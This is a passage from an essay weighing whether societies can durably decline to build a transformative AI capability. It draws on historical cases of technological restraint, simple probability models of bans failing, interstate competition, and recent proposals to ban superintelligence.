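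The history of multiples is much weaker evidence that the system can be built at all. Many people can pursue something impossible. For centuries, people looked for a way to draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. More people would not have helped, because no such method exists, as the mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882.

If few people would look for a capability, Clancy's lower rates are a better guide, and one researcher giving up can matter a great deal. He thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them beforehand. Potter is less worried, because his list includes some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples was still high. But he admits that this is weak evidence, because he did not calculate a separate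 rate for them. His list also could not include inventions of this kind that everybody missed.

AI systems could make these capabilities less dependent on a few people. In the apple example, 50 people a year were enough to clear most of the high branches within 20 years, and AI agents might make that many attempts cheaply. But the agents would still have to work on the neglected capabilities, and Tang and Yang found that AI research ideas were less spread out than those in human papers. If people also direct most of the agents towards problems that already attract attention, those problems will be solved long before the neglected ones.

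## Whether societies can decline to build a possible capability

The last of the five assumptions is that nobody permanently stops the capability from being built. A lasting decision not to build it would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters. Barnett and colleagues, who argue that technology follows a fixed "tech tree", think no such decision can last if a technology gives its owners a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

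### Why restraint might only delay

Barnett and colleagues discuss two cases that seem to contradict their argument. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power plants, and scientists around the world have held back from cloning people. They reply that giving up nuclear power was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for nearly the same price. Cloning has no such substitute, but a country that allowed it would wait a generation or more for any advantage, because clones take decades to grow up. Cloning has also been feasible for only about one generation, which they think is too short to show much.

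They expect restraint to fail when a technology has no good substitute and pays off quickly. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which are so much more powerful than other weapons that several countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. In the early 19th century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials read encrypted messages. That effort collapsed within five years because encryption software had spread over the internet.

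By this test, a system that can do any remote job would be very hard to stop. Companies could start using it within weeks, and the only substitute would be human workers. But Barnett and colleagues chose their examples to support an argument, so the list doesn't show how often bans fail.

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied to them in *Technocalvinism*. He objects that they start with a claim about all technology and then retreat to a claim about technologies with decisive advantages. He also calls their position unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people didn't develop must not have mattered much. This problem is less serious because people can often judge a technology's advantage before anyone builds it, as physicists did when they warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939.

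Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power long before either could compete with fossil fuels, as both now can. He also lists decisions that sped up AI, such as Google's choice to publish the design of the transformer and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which most people at the company did not expect to succeed. These examples show that people can change when technologies arrive and in what order, but not that people can keep one from ever arriving. Drago claims only that we can steer the near-term order.

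### Prevented, delayed or unused

The research group AI Impacts has collected cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and did not. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by its co-founder Katja Grace, gives a longer list. The inevitability argument requires only that a capability exist somewhere, so it matters what the restraint achieved in each case.

| Case | What happened | Result so far |
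|---|---|---|
| Cloning a person | No confirmed case, about 30 years after scientists first cloned a sheep from an adult cell | Prevented |
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Opponents stopped even small experiments | Delayed |
| Vaccines against strep A bacteria | The US regulator banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Delayed |
| Strong encryption | US controls collapsed within five years | Spread delayed |
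| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | The first such trial came after regulators had approved several vaccines | Unused when it would have helped most |
| Nuclear power | Some countries banned it or made it very expensive | Unused in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them, and none has used one in war since 1945 | Built, but spread and use limited |
| Gene-edited babies | A scientist in China created some and went to prison | Achieved, but hardly used |

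Most examples of societies restraining a technology are not counterexamples to the inevitability argument, because the capability exists anyway. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Roughly thirty states have considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, and most gave them up, but a few went ahead and built the weapons. Gene editing required even fewer people to go ahead while others held back.

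Human cloning is the best counterexample so far to the claim that every possible capability will eventually be built. Its advantages might be larger than Barnett and colleagues allow, since a country could in principle raise thousands of copies of its most gifted scientists. But they are right that 30 years is too short a time to settle what will eventually happen.

People can turn down very large benefits, as they did with reflecting sunlight, a form of geoengineering. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Yet climate scientists and campaigners effectively prevented research on it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the proposal to 1974 and the end of the scientific taboo to 2006, when the editor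 of a major climate journal broke it. A small scientific community had held back the field for about 30 years, but one respected person was able to reopen it, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

AI Impacts also explains how regulators can resist such large gains. Regulators have a strong reason to say no, because they get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, little credit if it goes well, and no blame for the benefits lost when they refuse. Social norms also help them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would be fined and would also lose its standing in medicine.

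The main weakness in these cases, as AI Impacts admits, is that it's often unclear who would have profited. A cooler planet would benefit almost everyone, so no company could charge for most of the benefit. Even a covid vaccine that arrived two months earlier might not have earned its maker much more. A company that owned the remote-work system could charge its customers directly, so the temptation to build it would be much stronger.

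Grace thinks people overestimate economic forces in general. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The delay shows that a large benefit doesn't guarantee quick action even when nobody is trying to stop a technology, though penicillin was eventually developed.

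Lists of historical cases of restraint probably leave out many, because people forget projects that never got beyond a plan. In the 1950s the physicist Edward Teller proposed a nuclear bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A weapon that size would have had little military use, though, so the case is weak evidence about whether societies can decline to build capabilities that many people want.

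### Many builders and one ban

Suppose 20 organisations are trying to build the remote-work system, and each independently has a 2% chance of success in any year. The chance that all of them fail for ten years is 0.98^200, or about 2%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

Now suppose that a ban binds all 20 organisations and has a 2% chance of failing in any year. The chance that it fails within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The yearly figure is still 2%, but it now applies to one ban instead of to each of 20 organisations. The chance that the system exists after ten years is lower than 18%, because someone still has to build it after the ban fails. If the 20 organisations resume work at their old rate, that chance is about 14%.

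A ban that covers only some of the organisations is much less effective:

| Organisations still trying | Chance that at least one succeeds within ten years |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 18% |

Stopping half of them lowers the chance by only 11 percentage points, while stopping the next five lowers it by another 23. The first to join an agreement may therefore see little benefit from stopping, which makes an agreement hard to start.

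These figures assume that the organisations have equal chances and that their attempts are independent. The attempts may not be independent if they all use the same method. If two large companies have most of the computing power, stopping those two could matter more than stopping the other 18.

The ban also has to keep working, because a single success by any builder defeats it. If the ban has a 2% chance of failing each year, the chance that it has failed is 64% after 50 years and 87% after a century. To have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, it would need an annual failure rate of about 1 in 14,000. No political institution has a record that could justify confidence in a rate that low.

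Under the hazard formula, a ban can last forever only if its yearly chance of failure keeps falling fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. Suppose the chance starts at 2% and falls by 5% a year, because people get used to the ban and inspectors get better at their work. The cumulative hazard then approaches 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the chance that the ban never fails is exp(−0.4), or about 67%. Some norms seem to get stronger with age. Few people today would defend slavery, which was legal in much of the world two centuries ago, although it still exists illegally.

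### When building gets cheaper

Falling costs have the opposite effect. Suppose the remote-work system would cost $10 billion to build today, ten organisations could afford it, and the cost halves every two years. Suppose also that each tenfold fall in cost lets ten times as many organisations afford it, and that each organisation that can afford the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of building it despite a ban.

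| Years from now | Cost | Organisations able to build it | Chance of a breach that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 10 | 1% |
| 7 | $1 billion | 100 | 10% |
| 13 | $100 million | 1,000 | 63% |
| 20 | $10 million | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

To keep the yearly risk at 1% for 20 years, the authorities would have to make each organisation a thousand times less likely to break the ban. I invented these numbers to illustrate how a ban that works well at first can fail even if no organisation becomes more likely to break it.

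Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described a similar process in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He argued that a breakthrough in AI is unlikely to come very late, because cheap computing power lets any PhD student afford the experiments.

Whether a society can decline to build something depends partly on what building it requires. Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, and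 the explanation would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered it too. Bostrom concludes that society could have survived only with extreme surveillance, if at all.

Specialised chips currently play a role in AI similar to that of enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. The largest training runs need enormous numbers of them, few companies can make them, and the data centres that house them use as much electricity as a town. Governments can find these data centres, but AI Impacts notes that it may be hard to tell whether one is training a forbidden system or updating a search engine, whereas it soon becomes clear when someone is building a nuclear reactor. Chips also keep getting cheaper for ordinary uses, and better methods reduce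 the number a given system requires. Once one system exists, a thief can copy its weights for almost nothing.

A ban on a capability might slow the fall in the cost of building it. AI Impacts reports that the cost of nuclear power at first fell by a steady percentage each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. US safety rules alone raised construction costs about tenfold. If AI companies could not sell or train systems above some limit, they would also learn less about building them. How much less is uncertain, because much of what they learn from permitted systems could also help with forbidden ones.

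### Competition between states

Dafoe studied technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. Critics of this view have said that technology only creates options, and people decide whether to use them. Dafoe replied that "military–economic competition" forces their decision. A group can ignore a new technology, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the group must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the rival.

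Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology as a result, which is probably too strong, since Japanese gunsmiths kept making some matchlock guns throughout the period. But the country did fall far behind Europe in weapons. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and demonstrated their cannon. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan's choice had lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone, which was unusually easy because the sea separated Japan from them.

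Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, also argue that competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology, because leaders who fear attack or coercion do more to promote it. But states mostly adopt technology that someone else has invented. Competition explains why a capability spreads once somebody has it, and it gives states a reason to build first if they expect a rival to. It doesn't show that every state would break an agreement that its rivals were keeping. Tokugawa Japan restricted guns while the rest of the world improved them, so it was outmatched when foreign steamships arrived. A ban that held everywhere would not expose a state to rivals who had kept developing the banned technology.

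This would be difficult because each state would have to trust that no other was secretly building steamships. Dafoe points out that military competition has declined in modern times, but that warnings about falling behind a rival can still strongly influence a country's politics.

The pressure to build a technology also depends on what it would do for its owner. Grace compares some kinds of AI to machines that nobody makes because they would be worse than useless. If a superintelligent system would probably destroy the people who built it, competitors gain no advantage by building one. No treaty is needed to prevent something that hardly anyone wants to do. This could make restraint on dangerous systems much easier than the history of weapons suggests, but only if the people who could build them agree about the danger. The argument helps little with the remote-work system, because many companies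 would expect to profit from it.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that incentives push societies in one direction but doubts that societies always end up where the incentives point. Similarly, water flows toward the ocean, but plenty of it is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish still live without much modern technology, but their choice not to use it has never stopped anyone else from inventing it.

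The reply's better argument is that how a society reaches an unavoidable outcome matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while India's independence displaced millions and left hundreds of thousands dead. Bostrom likewise thinks timing would matter even if every possible technology were certain to arrive, because a delay can give people time to develop protection first. So a pause could be worth a great deal even if it only delays a capability.

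People may also get better at coordinating. Better ways to verify agreements, perhaps with help from AI, could allow bans to work where they would have failed in the past. Past failures would then be weaker evidence that societies can't hold back. But the institutions to enforce a worldwide ban might take many decades to build, and some experts expect AI to do every human task before then.

### Restraint on AI so far

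On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

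A US poll that the institute released with the statement found that 64% of people thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted strong regulation of AI, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said this meant that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing a race. Still, public opinion could make restraint easier, since public opposition did much to limit nuclear power.

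The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, so it would require only a delay even if every government adopted it. Some politicians want to go further. In early September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain sought a ban. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that US lawmakers presented a bill on 23 September to make the ban permanent and create a federal department to enforce it.

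The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the bill would pause development of advanced AI until the new agency had written its rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

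The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than the 2025 statement does. The statement covers AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the bill covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. If the remote-work system were only as good as ordinary workers, it might not meet the statement's definition, but it would clearly meet the bill's. But the bill binds nobody until it becomes law, and a US law alone would leave other countries free to continue.

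The US government already has some control over when companies release their models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. This shows that a government can act quickly against a leading AI company, but it only restricted the use of models that companies had already built.

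International limits are less advanced. World leaders at the United Nations called in September for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for slower development and more coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. Past bans suggest that acting before another one may be difficult. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power and of trials that infect volunteers still cite accidents and scandals from decades ago, so such events may have done much to create and preserve restrictions on both.

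OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the leading laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. In 2023 they had warned that even global surveillance might fail to stop its development. They now sound more hopeful about coordination, but they aren't proposing to stop. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a cap on how far AI may surpass people would still allow a system that only matches them.

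### Can calling it inevitable make it so?

Drago thinks that calling a technology inevitable makes it more likely to be built. AI companies depend on a few very talented researchers, and people are more willing to join a project if they think it will happen without them. The belief also relieves them of blame. He notes that Mechanize was recruiting and that its founders behave as if the outcome depends on them. He compares this to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one.

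That comparison is a little unfair. Barnett and colleagues say that people can choose whether to hasten full automation, and they want it sooner because they expect great benefits, including medical cures. A person can consistently believe that something is inevitable and work to make it happen sooner. Both sides also have a commercial interest, since Mechanize wants to automate jobs and Drago's company builds AI meant to keep people competitive. Neither side has measured how much talk of inevitability affects people's decisions.

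Persuading laboratories that a system is inevitable could lead them to build it, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose ten laboratories each value a world in which nobody builds the system at 10 points. Building it is worth 4 points to a laboratory, and holding back while someone else builds it is worth nothing. A laboratory should then hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all nine others will. If it gives each rival an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all nine do is 0.95^9, or 63%, so it holds back. If it gives each rival an 85% chance, the chance that all nine hold back falls to 23%, so it builds. If all ten laboratories reason this way, this fairly small loss of trust is enough to make them all build the system.

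But if building were worth 12 points to each laboratory, all ten would build regardless of what they believed about the others, and telling them that the capability was inevitable, or that they had a choice, would change nothing. So the self-fulfilling belief is a danger only where most of the builders would prefer that nobody built. Altman and Brockman's post suggests that some of them may feel this way about superintelligence, at least if it meant losing control. There is much less evidence that companies feel this way about automating remote work.

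The post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* argues from past cases of restraint that "inevitable" is "a choice, not a physical law". It is right that no physical law makes AGI inevitable, but no single person or country makes the choice. Dafoe warns that people who want to shape history may, if given a naive idea of what is possible, spend their effort where competition will cancel it out. For instance, a country that banned the remote-work system on the assumption that others would follow might stop ten of the 20 organisations trying to build it. The other ten would still have an 87% chance of success within ten years, and they might be less careful than those that stopped.

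The opposite mistake is to treat any pressure that can't be removed as if it were infinitely strong. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI often reason this way, and so see no value in a pause that can't last forever. In the example of the ten laboratories, the pressure to build is limited, and each laboratory would hold back if it were about 90% confident that each of its rivals would too. They already agree that restraint would be best, so more warnings about the danger would add little, but inspections that let the laboratories check on each other might be enough.
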